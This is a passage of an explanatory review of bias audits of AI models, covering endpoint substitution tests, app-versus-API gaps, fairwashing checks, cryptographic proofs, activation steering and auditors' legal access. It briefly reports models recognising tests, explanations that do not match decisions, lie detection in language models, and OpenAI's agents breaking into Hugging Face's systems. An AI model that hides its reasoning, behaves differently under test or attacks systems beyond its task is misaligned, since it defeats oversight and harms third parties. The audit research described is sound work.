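$$z = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}(s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is the negative log probability of the token at position $t$, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance that the model itself would produce at that position. A high score means that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write the reply.

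Honest serving choices tend to shift all the scores together, while a substitute model produces some replies with unusually high scores. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the scores average zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. The endpoint fails if that count is higher than the claimed model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 honest configurations.

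The researchers tried this on real endpoints for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. None of the 26 ordinary endpoints had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. With 200 requests, the test had at least 69% power to detect 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings, and each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test almost never detected the substitution.

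The test also flagged an endpoint whose provider openly adds its own instructions, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. This would be a false alarm for a customer worried that the provider had substituted a cheaper model, but it is useful to someone auditing bias because the added instructions could affect how the model treats people.

None of these studies measured whether the substituted or compressed models were more biased. *Same Model, Different People* found that small numerical differences changed a fairness verdict only when the result was already uncertain, so mild compression may matter little to an audit with a clear result. A substituted model, however, could have any level of bias. The safest course is to find out which company serves the model to the employer and test it through that company.

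### Products that add instructions, filters, memory or search

Even if the API serves the same model as a product, the product may behave differently because its developer has added hidden instructions, filters, memory or web search.

Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the closest matching APIs between March and May 2026. Averaged over nine tests, all seven scored lower in the app than through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 percentage points. Some individual tests had much larger differences. In one, the chatbot judged two versions of a personal dispute, with the moral situation reversed in the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the person telling the story in both versions far more often in the app, and scored 28.4 points lower there.

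Changing from the API to the app could also reverse which of two models looked better:

| Test | Model | Accuracy through the API | Accuracy through the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| BBQ (social bias) | GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| WinoGrande (everyday reasoning) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| WinoGrande (everyday reasoning) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3% | 89.0% |

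The reversal on BBQ is weak evidence because the researchers used only 200 of its questions. GPT 5.4 leads by fewer than three questions through the API, and GPT 5.3 leads by about six in the app. The researchers also reported accuracy on BBQ, not its bias score. If an app is slightly less accurate for everyone, the gap between groups may still be the same as in the API. It is therefore still largely unknown how well bias findings from an API apply to an app.

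To make the API's answers match the app's more closely, Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of the app's hidden instructions to their API requests. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent from run to run as the app's, but the average absolute difference in accuracy between the two only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, so the instructions could still be a cause of the difference, but the result shows that an outside auditor can't easily rebuild an app from its API.

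The comparison is limited because the researchers could not confirm that each app and its API ran exactly the same model, so some of the difference may come from the models themselves. They also turned off memory, along with web search and other tools where possible, so the apps they tested had fewer features than the ones most people use.

Memory could strongly affect bias. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* notes that memory and extended dialogue are part of how people experience a chatbot, while an API audit usually starts every conversation from scratch. Tonneau and colleagues found that models can respond differently to demographic signals in earlier conversations. An app that stores a user's past messages may have many such signals that are missing from the auditor's prompt.

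Search changes what the model reads before it answers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, found that apps and APIs differed in whether they displayed sources, which websites they used and how they combined types of source. For example, an auditor checking whether a chatbot recommends minority-owned businesses less often would have to test the app.

Changes to an app may also never reach the API. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 that someone monitoring only the API could have missed. In each, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. xAI, which makes Grok, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a faulty update for the third.

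To audit a hiring tool that a company has built on an API, the auditor needs the company's own instructions, filters and reference documents, or a way to run at least part of the audit set through the finished tool. The chatbot app is irrelevant to such an audit.

### Checks that auditors and users get the same answers

A provider might also answer auditors differently from ordinary users, deliberately or not. Researchers have proposed several checks for this, which differ mainly in what they require of the provider.

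#### Comparing the API with an independent source

An auditor can compare the API's answers with answers from a source the provider does not control, such as records collected from users. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, proves that such a source is necessary, because an auditor who sees only the API cannot distinguish a fair system from an unfair one whose API gives fair answers, no matter how many queries the auditor sends.

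The sources may disagree even when the provider is honest. Suppose the API takes a person's sex as an input but the public records show only a first name. The auditor has to guess the sex, and some guesses will be wrong. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore count the mismatches and test whether there are too many. If $q$ is the mismatch rate for an honest provider and $\gamma$ is the share of compared answers that the provider has altered, the expected mismatch rate is

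$$\gamma(1-q)+(1-\gamma)q$$

In the experiment with census data, guesses based on names were right 94.2% of the time, so $q$ was 5.8%. With 127 comparisons, an honest provider would produce about seven mismatches on average, and more than 12 only about 3% of the time. A provider that altered one answer in ten would produce about 19 on average. The check detected manipulation 70% of the time when the auditor used 127 of 750 queries for comparisons.

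The auditor must estimate $q$ from outside sources such as a census, because a provider that supplied the figure could set it high enough to make real discrepancies look like noise. Estimating $q$ is particularly difficult for chatbots, since legitimate differences between an app and its API also produce mismatches, and no outside source records how common they are.

#### Pooling real queries

Hospitals, employers and non-profits have real cases that would make good test inputs, but each may have only a few, and privacy rules can prevent them from sharing them. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, propose that each organisation query the model with its own cases and share only four numbers: how many cases it sent from each of two groups, and how many in each group got a favourable decision. Adding up these counts across organisations gives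 the same demographic parity gap that a single auditor would calculate from all the cases.

An invented example shows why they add the counts instead of averaging each organisation's result:

| | Favourable decisions, group A | Favourable decisions, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 45 of 90 | 5 of 10 |
| Hospital 2 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 |
| Both | 46 of 100 | 14 of 100 |

Neither hospital finds a gap among its own patients, but the gap across both hospitals is 32 percentage points. Like any difference in selection rates, this gap doesn't show that the model treats similar patients differently.

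A participant who sides with the provider could report false counts. In an experiment with 20 honest participants and no safeguards, two dishonest ones were enough for a model with a 23-point gap to pass the audit. The researchers' system, Auditopus, collects counts over many rounds and gives less weight to participants whose new counts don't fit their own earlier ones. It doesn't penalise an organisation just for having unusual cases.

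Auditopus reduced the error in the estimated gap by up to 78% on average compared with having no safeguards. Even when 49% of participants were dishonest, it never passed a model that was moderately or very unfair. Nearly fair models were harder to judge because a small error could change the verdict.

These results assume that the provider can't distinguish the participants' queries from ordinary traffic. That assumption is more plausible for real cases than for invented ones. Biswas and colleagues also assume that dishonest participants don't collude, and that the honest participants' cases together represent the people the model serves.

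#### Hiding which answers count

Regulators often can't keep an audit secret, but they can hide which answers they will use. In the protocol by Godinot and colleagues, the provider runs its model on a large set of inputs agreed with the auditor. The auditor then looks up the answers for a smaller audit set using *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for reading a database entry without revealing which one. The provider also sends a short digital summary of the full set of answers, so the auditor can check that the provider doesn't change them afterwards.

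Godinot and colleagues prove that hiding the audit set forces a dishonest provider to falsify substantially more answers to conceal the same gap. This makes it easier to catch, provided the auditor already knows some of the model's real answers from another source. If the provider falsifies $m$ of $n$ answers and can't recognise the $k$ answers that the auditor can verify, the probability of catching at least one is roughly

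$$1-\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^k$$

With 20 verifiable answers in a set of 400, the auditor would have about a 10% chance of catching at least one falsified answer if two were falsified, and an 88% chance if 40 were.

The protocol requires no change to the model and little extra work from the auditor. But the provider has to process more inputs than the audit uses, and a regulator needs the legal power to impose the protocol, which a journalist or university researcher would not normally have.

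#### Mathematical and cryptographic proofs

A provider can also do most of the testing itself and let the auditor check the result. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how far this can reduce the auditor's work. An ordinary test needs on the order of 10,000 evaluated replies to verify an error rate to within one percentage point. In the simplest version of the paper's method, the auditor chooses the inputs, the provider reports the result for each, and the auditor re-evaluates a random few.

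If the reported rate is off by at least a point, at least 1% of the individual results must be false. Re-evaluating 300 of them would reveal a false one with a probability of about 95%:

$$1-0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

At one minute per reply, judging the replies takes five hours instead of 167. For real-world data, the auditor still has to collect all 10,000 or so inputs, so the method helps most when judging replies takes more work than collecting inputs. Couteau and colleagues also assume that the model stays the same throughout. Their method verifies the provider's results for that model but doesn't check whether the provider serves it to customers.

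*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) addresses that problem with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let a provider prove a statement about its model without revealing the weights. The provider first proves that a particular model meets a fairness limit on a test dataset. While the provider serves customers, the system keeps a tamper-evident record of their queries and the answers. The auditor later selects some of these records at random, and the provider must prove that the certified model produced those answers and was also fair across the real queries.

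The extra work adds only about 0.23 seconds to each query, so customers would barely notice it. The later proofs take much longer, about 9.7 seconds per query for a neural network with 42.5 million parameters. An earlier method made customers wait about four minutes, even for a network with only 130 parameters. Language models are far larger than either network. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with 7 billion parameters would need about 27 minutes per query.

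OATH covers models that produce a score and turn it into a decision, such as approving a loan, so it can't certify free text. It also requires data on which group each customer belongs to, and the audits under New York City's Local Law 144 suggest that this information is often missing. When both conditions hold, however, OATH provides the most direct evidence that one certified model served everyone. Franzese and colleagues designed it to work even if the provider is dishonest.

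#### Verifying what the provider discloses

Some methods make audits more efficient by relying on information from the provider, such as its training data or the type of model it uses. Le Merrer and Tredan (2026), in *Fade to grey*, warn that each fact the auditor relies on gives the provider another chance to mislead. Relying on such information also ties the audit to one kind of system, whereas a query-only test works on any model. They accept that queries alone are inefficient, but describe relying on them as a constraint on outside auditors more than a choice.

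One of their examples is a method that guarantees an estimate of bias will stay valid after the audit. The provider has to declare what type of model it runs, such as a neural network with three layers, and any later version must be of that type and agree with the answers given during the audit. The guarantee doesn't hold if the declaration is false. Even a true declaration gives little protection with a very large model, which is flexible enough to repeat a limited number of audited answers while treating other people differently.

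Le Merrer and Tredan conclude that auditors should rely on as few disclosures as possible, and only on those that someone can verify by outside means, such as a legal power to inspect data on the company's servers. A pinned version number doesn't meet that standard by itself, although monitoring the endpoint can at least reveal a later change. The instructions that an employer gives an auditor for its hiring tool don't meet it by themselves either, but the auditor can check them by building a copy of the tool from them and comparing it with the real one.

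## What queries cannot show about bias

Even when an API faithfully serves the right model, an auditor sees only inputs and outputs. Cen and Alur consider this access the minimum for a meaningful audit, and Casper and colleagues consider it too little for a rigorous one, so they disagree about when an auditor should get more.

### The argument that queries are the minimum

Cen and Alur reason as follows:

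1. An audit has to establish how one particular system behaves.
2. The training data, the training procedure and the model's architecture do not settle this, because developers can start from any one of them and end up with models that differ in accuracy and fairness.
3. The trained model does settle it.
4. Query access is the weakest form of access to a trained model, so it gives away the fewest trade secrets.

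An auditor needs at least query access, whatever else the provider shares. For example, Facebook's news feed around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. An auditor who read that rule could have guessed that it would promote emotional posts, but not how much harm it would do. Facebook's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation.

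The third premise holds only if the queries pass through everything that affects the decision, including an employer's instructions and any filters. With that condition added, the argument is hard to fault.

Cen and Alur add that one test can serve different systems. An auditor who sends résumés and counts how many lead to interviews can use the same résumés on a simple scoring formula, on a language model, and again after the provider changes the architecture. A test of a model's internals usually has to be rebuilt for each model. This matters to a regulator who has to compare many hiring tools.

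Even in their view, queries cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and a test of average behaviour may not show whether the model treated a particular applicant unreasonably.

### The argument that queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues rest their case on three main premises.

Auditors cannot test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they can miss failures on the inputs they leave out. This is less of a problem for estimating an average, because a random sample of 1,000 résumés gives about the same margin of error whether there are a million possible résumés or a trillion. The problem is serious when failures are rare. If a model mistreats one applicant in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of missing every such case.

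**Auditors cannot study the components separately.** Suppose a hiring tool discards résumés with a gap in employment before a language model scores the rest. The API returns "reject" whether the filter or the model rejected the résumé. An auditor could find that the tool rejects more women, and could use paired inputs to trace this to employment gaps, but would not know which component was responsible.

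**A model can pass simple tests while its reasoning stays biased.** A developer who knows the tests can make this more likely by training the model to pass them. Language models may also recognise a test, as Vohra and Ravikiran found when they showed models near-identical applications. Asking a model to explain its answer is a poor remedy because the explanation often does not match what determined the answer.

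Casper and colleagues also point out that a finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists but not that none does. They think a model's internals could provide better evidence that a failure is absent. Their example is a chatbot that may flatter its users' political views. If no classifier could tell from the chatbot's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the chatbot would be unlikely to treat the two differently.

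Few hiring models could pass the equivalent test for sex, because a language model given the name "Emily" will normally represent it as female. The important question is then whether the model uses that information in its decision.

### How much extra access helps

Cen and Alur would start with queries and add only the access a particular test requires. They think full access to the development process is often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have the model's internals and development records whenever the public expects a high level of scrutiny. They also want every audit to state what access it had.

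Cen has since helped test the question experimentally. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying how many queries each network received, how large it was, and how much of the audited model it could see.

In the first task, the networks estimated the demographic parity gap of small classifiers with five input features. For all but the smallest networks, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the classifiers' internals cut it by only 1 to 3. This result nearly follows from the definition of the gap, which is a difference between average outputs, but it does support using queries to estimate the gap.

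In the second task, the networks had to spot false answers from a dishonest developer, who sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input. With only the model's predictions, their AUC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries they had. Access to the raw score and all the hidden layers raised the AUC by about 0.19 on average. Internal access was therefore much more useful for checking the evidence than for calculating the gap.

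Both tasks used small artificial classifiers. In a third task, the networks had to detect when four large language models were lying. They detected the type of lie they had trained on almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.67 for other types. A test that works only in the setting where it was developed can therefore also mislead an auditor who reads a model's internals.

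### Changing gender or race inside a model

The most direct evidence that paired inputs can miss a bias comes from Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They left the text of each application alone and changed how strongly the model represented gender or race while it read the text. For gender, this *activation steering* worked as follows:

1. They gave the model sentences full of gender stereotypes and recorded its activations.
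2. They weighted each sentence by how strongly the model itself associated it with women or with men, and combined the results into one direction, the *steering vector*.
3. They took a set of test applications, removed any explicit mention of gender, and shifted the model's activations along that direction in 11 steps, from strongly masculine to strongly feminine.
4. They recorded the model's answer at each step and fitted a straight line through the answers. The slope of the line measures how sensitive the decision is to gender.

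If $h$ is the model's activations for an application and $v$ is the steering vector, the shifted activations are

$$h' = h - \rho\,\hat{v} + \lambda v$$

where $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to a length of 1. The term $\rho$ is how far the application already leans towards one gender, so subtracting $\rho\,\hat{v}$ moves it to a neutral point. The auditor then sets $\lambda$ anywhere from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). For race, the researchers built the vector from sentences in African American English and standard American English.

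They tried the method on four simulated decisions:

- **Credit scoring:** rate 1,000 loan applicants, described by their finances and personal circumstances, as good or bad risks.
- **Criminal trials:** convict or acquit a defendant, or choose between life imprisonment and death, when the only evidence is something the defendant said.
- **University admissions:** accept or reject an applicant based on grades, activities, recommendation letters and a first name.
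- **Medical diagnosis:** answer multiple-choice exam questions about a patient.

The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, plus three models adapted for law, finance and medicine. All had open weights and about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

In the credit task, changing the applicant's stated gender had little effect, but steering sometimes had a much larger one. The table gives the effect on the probability of a "bad" rating, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the model rated women as better risks than men.

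| Model | Stated gender changed | Steering | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 |

The methods differed most in the trials. The legal model, Saul-7B, convicted speakers of African American English 2.91 points more often than speakers of standard English. Steering the model towards its representation of Black speakers gave a score of 19.66.

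These figures use slightly different scales. The paired figure is the difference between two groups, while the steering figure is the change per unit of $\lambda$. Because $\lambda$ runs from −1 to 1, Llama's score of 5.11 means a difference of about 10 points between the most masculine and most feminine settings.

Steering did not find bias everywhere. Most models showed an effect of less than one point on admissions and medical diagnosis by either method.

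### Whether the internal change matches real treatment

A steering score does not measure how the model treats people, because the model does not assess real applicants with $\lambda$ set to 1. Cyberey and colleagues checked in several ways whether the score predicts unequal treatment.

They first returned to ordinary inputs by adding first names to the credit applications, using US birth records to find what share of the people with each name were female. Names that the steering vector placed further towards the feminine end tended to belong to women, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.82. When they used only the most strongly gendered names, Llama's gap was 4.26 points, close to the steering score. Fin-Llama3 had seemed to rate women as worse risks when the researchers changed the stated gender, but it rated them as better risks when they used names, which matched the steering result.

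This is good evidence that steering had detected something real. But Llama's gap fell to 1.26 points when the researchers included every name whose bearers are more than 90% one sex, a group that probably covers most applicants' names. Names used exclusively by one sex may also differ in other ways, such as how common they are. The names test changed only the text, so an auditor without access to the activations could have run it. Steering's advantage was that the researchers didn't have to know in advance which wording would bring out the bias.

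The credit figures also come from the probabilities the model assigns to "good" and "bad", which an ordinary API may not return. A five-point shift in probability changes the verdict only for applicants near the cut-off, unless the model samples its answer from those probabilities.

The evidence from the trials is much weaker. The table shows four measures of the racial gap in convictions, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean more convictions for Black defendants.

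| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Steering, dialect data | Steering, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Cyberey and colleagues emphasise that the two steering vectors always agree on the direction of the bias, while the two kinds of input often disagree on its size or direction. This agreement favours steering, but two consistent measurements can both measure the wrong thing. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, every model convicted Black defendants less often. Hofmann and colleagues found a similar split between what models associate with Black people and what they associate with the dialect. The trial results had no equivalent of the names test to decide between the methods. Saul-7B's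 score also fell from 19.66 to 4.62 with a vector from different data, which the researchers attribute to differences in the two vectors' layers and scales.

Steering might also disturb something other than gender. Cyberey and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in each model's credit ratings came from other facts, such as credit history. For the five most influential facts, steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. So steering seems to leave the rest of the application intact. It may still change more than gender, because the sentences used to build the vector describe stereotyped traits and jobs as well as men and women. The method also assumes that a model represents gender along a single straight line, which may not be true of every concept.

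To predict real outcomes, an auditor would also need to know where real applications fall along the vector. If steering changes the "bad" rating by 5 points per unit, and men's and women's applications differ by 0.2 units on average, the expected gap from this source is about 1 point. An auditor with the activations and a set of real applications could measure how far apart the two groups are along the vector. Cyberey and colleagues did not do this, so their scores are best read as a warning of how the model could behave when an application strongly signals gender or race.

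There is stronger evidence that such representations can drive hiring decisions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that adding details such as a company's name, culture and selective hiring policy to prompts brought out racial and gender gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. When the researchers neutralised the directions for race and gender in the models' activations, the gaps typically fell below 1%. Because this reduced a measured gap in outcomes, the internal change clearly affects decisions. Queries with more realistic prompts were enough to find the gaps.

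### Searching for unknown biases with queries

Better queries can partly address the objection that auditors test only for biases they think of. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated search that needs only a model's written answers. One language model reads a few applications and proposes characteristics that might affect the decision. The system then writes two versions of each application, with and without the characteristic, and compares the tested model's decisions using McNemar's test.

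The system also checks the reasoning that the model writes before its verdict. If a characteristic changes verdicts but the model cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the verdict changed, the system reports an *unverbalized bias*. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when an applicant belonged to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the verdict changed.

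Across seven models and three tasks, the search found known biases, mostly in favour of women and minority applicants, and some that auditors might not have thought to test for. Two Gemma models approved more loans when the application was written in a formal tone, and QwQ-32B preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job did not require it. When the researchers planted hidden biases in a model, the search detected 85% of them.

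The search can still find only what the first model proposes. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that tracing exactly how a characteristic affects a decision requires more than black-box access. They can show that the tested model's stated reasons are incomplete, but not what its full reasons were.

### Whether outcomes differ, why, and who is responsible

Much of the disagreement goes away once the auditor specifies what the audit is supposed to establish.

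| What the auditor wants to know | Evidence | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Do outcomes differ between groups? | Selection rates or error rates | Queries with representative inputs, or records of real decisions |
| Does a signal of sex or race change the outcome? | Paired inputs | Queries |
| Which part of the system causes the change? | Tests of each component; steering | Separate access to the components; white-box access |
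| How did the system come to behave this way? | Training data, objectives and design choices | Outside-the-box access |
| Who knew, and who could have prevented it? | Internal test results, instructions, logs and correspondence | Outside-the-box access from both the provider and its customer |

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, takes a view close to Cen and Alur's on differences in outcomes. Its *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) states that the access required depends on the question, and that inputs and outputs may be enough for a researcher to check whether a system's results have broken discrimination law.

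NTIA treats access to the inputs and outputs of past decisions as another name for black-box access, but those are records, which query access does not provide. New York City's hiring law concerns a tool's impact rather than its reasoning, so Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than query access if the auditor knows what the real applicants are like.

Under such a law, a high steering score is not a violation if selection rates are equal. An employer could still use the score to decide what to check before using the model on a new group of applicants.

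Queries can only partly explain why outcomes differ. A paired test can establish that a name lowered a score, but not how the model came to treat the name that way. Inspecting the model's weights may not reveal the cause either. For example, the US health algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs did so because its designers had chosen to predict costs. An auditor would find that decision most easily in the design documents.

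Responsibility is harder still to establish, because the evidence is usually split between companies. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after something has gone wrong, describes the usual split. A company that uses another firm's model has the instructions, logs and records of the model's actions, while the model's owner has the weights and training data. An outside regulator starts with none of this evidence and depends on both companies' cooperation.

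Suppose a hiring tool rejects older applicants. The employer is probably responsible for much of this if its instructions asked for "digital natives". The provider bears more responsibility if the model also rejects them under neutral instructions, especially if the provider's own tests had revealed the problem. An auditor who has the employer's instructions could use queries to compare the model's behavior under those instructions and neutral ones, but would need the provider's records to find out whether it knew about the problem.

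Zaccour and colleagues blame limited access for many disputes over audit methods. More access would settle disputes about missing data or a badly copied model, but not about which fairness measure is right.

### Internal analysis without releasing the weights

Providers resist white-box audits mainly because leaked weights would give away the whole model. Auditors can study the internals without taking a copy.

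A *research API* offers functions that an ordinary one lacks, such as reading activations or applying a steering vector. Casper and colleagues call it *de facto white-box access* when auditors can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its parameters. Commercial APIs already provide a little of this access. For example, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5, which changes the model's weights, without showing them the weights.

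*Remote execution* goes further by letting auditors write their own analysis. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes a version that the non-profit built into its software, PySyft:

1. The provider puts the real model or data on a server, along with a fake version that has the same format.
2. The auditor downloads the fake version and uses it to write and test the audit code.
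3. The auditor submits the code to the provider.
4. The provider reviews the code and, if it approves, allows it to run on the real version.
5. The auditor receives the result and nothing else.

In principle, an auditor could submit a steering test this way and get back only the slopes. OpenMined also proposes letting a third organisation contribute data without revealing it to the others. That could help in bias audits, where the provider often does not know its users' sex or race but another organisation may.

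The simplest version of remote execution requires the auditor to trust that the model or data on the server is genuine, though OpenMined describes more elaborate versions that add verification. The provider also reads the auditor's code before running it, so it learns exactly what the auditor is testing and can refuse an awkward request. Remote execution is therefore a poor substitute for queries that the provider can't distinguish from ordinary traffic, and an auditor would benefit from using both.

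A third option is for the auditor to work on the provider's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Being on site does not guarantee deep access. Goyal and colleagues describe an outside investigation at OpenAI's offices after its agents had broken into another company's systems. Three researchers had six days and seven agreed questions, and they could not query the main model involved.

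All of these arrangements carry security risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rated them after workshops with evaluators, AI companies and security specialists. Google supported the project. The ratings are expert judgments and not measured rates of harm:

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing its safety controls |
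|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Reading the internals | High | Not applicable | Medium |
| Changing the internals | Medium | High | High |

Even ordinary queries carry some risk, because a competitor can train an imitation on the answers. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous overall, and they include changes to activations. Steering would therefore count as high-risk access, although it changes activations only while the model processes an input and leaves the weights unchanged. A provider could remove much of the danger by testing a separate copy that no customer uses.

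Letting auditors read a model's internals is harder to make safe, because they may be able to reconstruct the weights from other values. Casper and colleagues give the example of an API that returns the products of weights and activations, which would let anyone who also had the activations work out the weights. They conclude that designing an API that is both flexible and secure is still an unsolved problem, and suggest a procedure for settling disputes when a provider objects to a request.

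Other safeguards include computers that block file exports, access that expires automatically, and logs of everything the auditor does. According to Hurel and colleagues, no international standard existed as of May 2026 for giving outsiders access to the most advanced models, so each provider could set its own terms.

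## Who is allowed to query, and on what terms

An auditor with an API key can send a model thousands of résumés in an afternoon, but the provider's terms may forbid it, and the provider can close the account before the audit is finished. Outsiders cannot query some other systems at all.

### Systems without a public API

Many hiring and credit models have no public API. An employer buys a screening tool and gives logins only to its own staff, and a bank runs its credit model on its own servers. Unless the company agrees to help, an outsider can reach the model only by applying for a job or a loan.

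Auditors can test some hiring systems by posing as applicants. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described an audit that computer scientists Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove planned for sites such as LinkedIn and Monster. They would create profiles for invented job-seekers, post invented jobs, and check whether race, gender or age affected how each site ranked the candidates. They would label every profile and advertisement as fake to avoid misleading anyone. That precaution was sensible at the time, but if a language model ranks the candidates today, the label could reveal the test to the model.

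Credit models are hard to test with invented applicants because a lender normally looks up the applicant's credit file, which an invented person does not have. Knowingly making a false statement in a loan application to a US bank can also be a federal crime. People who test lenders for discrimination therefore usually ask about a loan without applying, so no model scores them. To test the model itself, an auditor needs the lender's cooperation or a regulator's powers.

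### Terms of service, bans and prices

An auditor who uses an API has to accept the provider's terms of service, which usually include a usage policy. A company can respond to a violation by closing the account or taking legal action (Longpre et al., 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*). A ban on false information rules out made-up job-seeker profiles, and a ban on automated access rules out scripts that operate a website. A ban on hateful content could apply to an auditor who is checking whether a moderation service recognises slurs.

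In 2024, companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often prohibited research into their models' vulnerabilities in their terms, according to Goldman's *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’*. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of seven leading developers gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. Some developers ran access programs for researchers but did not always reply to applicants. According to Stanford HAI, researchers who got no reply had to keep waiting or start without approval and risk losing their accounts.

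In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. Facebook said it had to protect users' privacy under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC replied that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Samuel Levine, who wrote that reply, now heads the New York City department that enforces the hiring-audit law.

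A ban can also ruin an audit that is nearly complete, since the auditor may have answers for one group but not yet for the other. The threat of a ban may be enough to deter people. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws.

A simple hiring audit may cost a few hundred dollars or less, but price is a serious obstacle for investigations of AI agents, which can use far more computation. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that the evaluator METR used about $400,000 of API credits to investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied the credits for free. Few universities could have paid for them, but an auditor who relies on such gifts needs the goodwill of the company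 under investigation. METR also did the analysis with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

Providers can also withdraw an interface, as Jigsaw is doing with Perspective API, or remove a feature such as log probabilities. They normally have no duty to keep either available so that others can check published findings.

### US law on automated testing

For years, researchers in the US worried that breaking a website's terms might be a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". If a site's terms ban fake profiles, a prosecutor could argue that anyone who makes one is accessing the site without authorization.

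In June 2016, Wilson, Mislove, Christian Sandvig and others sued the government to settle the question before anyone was prosecuted. Sandvig had led the 2014 paper that proposed auditing internet platforms in this way. By 2020, only Wilson and Mislove's claim remained. A Justice Department official testified that he did not expect a prosecution over research like theirs, but said one was not impossible.

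The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in March 2020 that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA. It reasoned that the law protects the private parts of the internet, which sites close off with a barrier such as a password. Terms of service are a poor substitute for a barrier because they are long, easily changed and rarely read. If breaking them were a crime, every website owner could in effect write criminal law. The court also relied on the principle that judges should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour.

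The ruling left several risks in place. The court noted that breaking a site's terms could still lead to civil liability, and it did not decide whether the site can withdraw permission by sending someone a letter. According to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr* (2016), the ruling was also just one judge's opinion, and no order stopped the government from prosecuting. The researchers appealed.

The Supreme Court then took up a similar question in *Van Buren v. United States*, about a Georgia police officer who had looked up a number plate for money. In June 2021, it ruled that the CFAA does not cover people who are entitled to use a system but use it for an improper purpose. The ACLU of D.C. saw the ruling as confirming its victory and dropped the appeal. The ruling was a major improvement for auditors, but it expressly left open whether only a technical barrier can limit access, or whether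 a contract can too.

The Justice Department narrowed the risk further in 2022, when it told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. More useful for bias auditors, the same policy says prosecutors should not charge conduct such as making fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites. But a later administration could change the policy, and it does not bind private companies.

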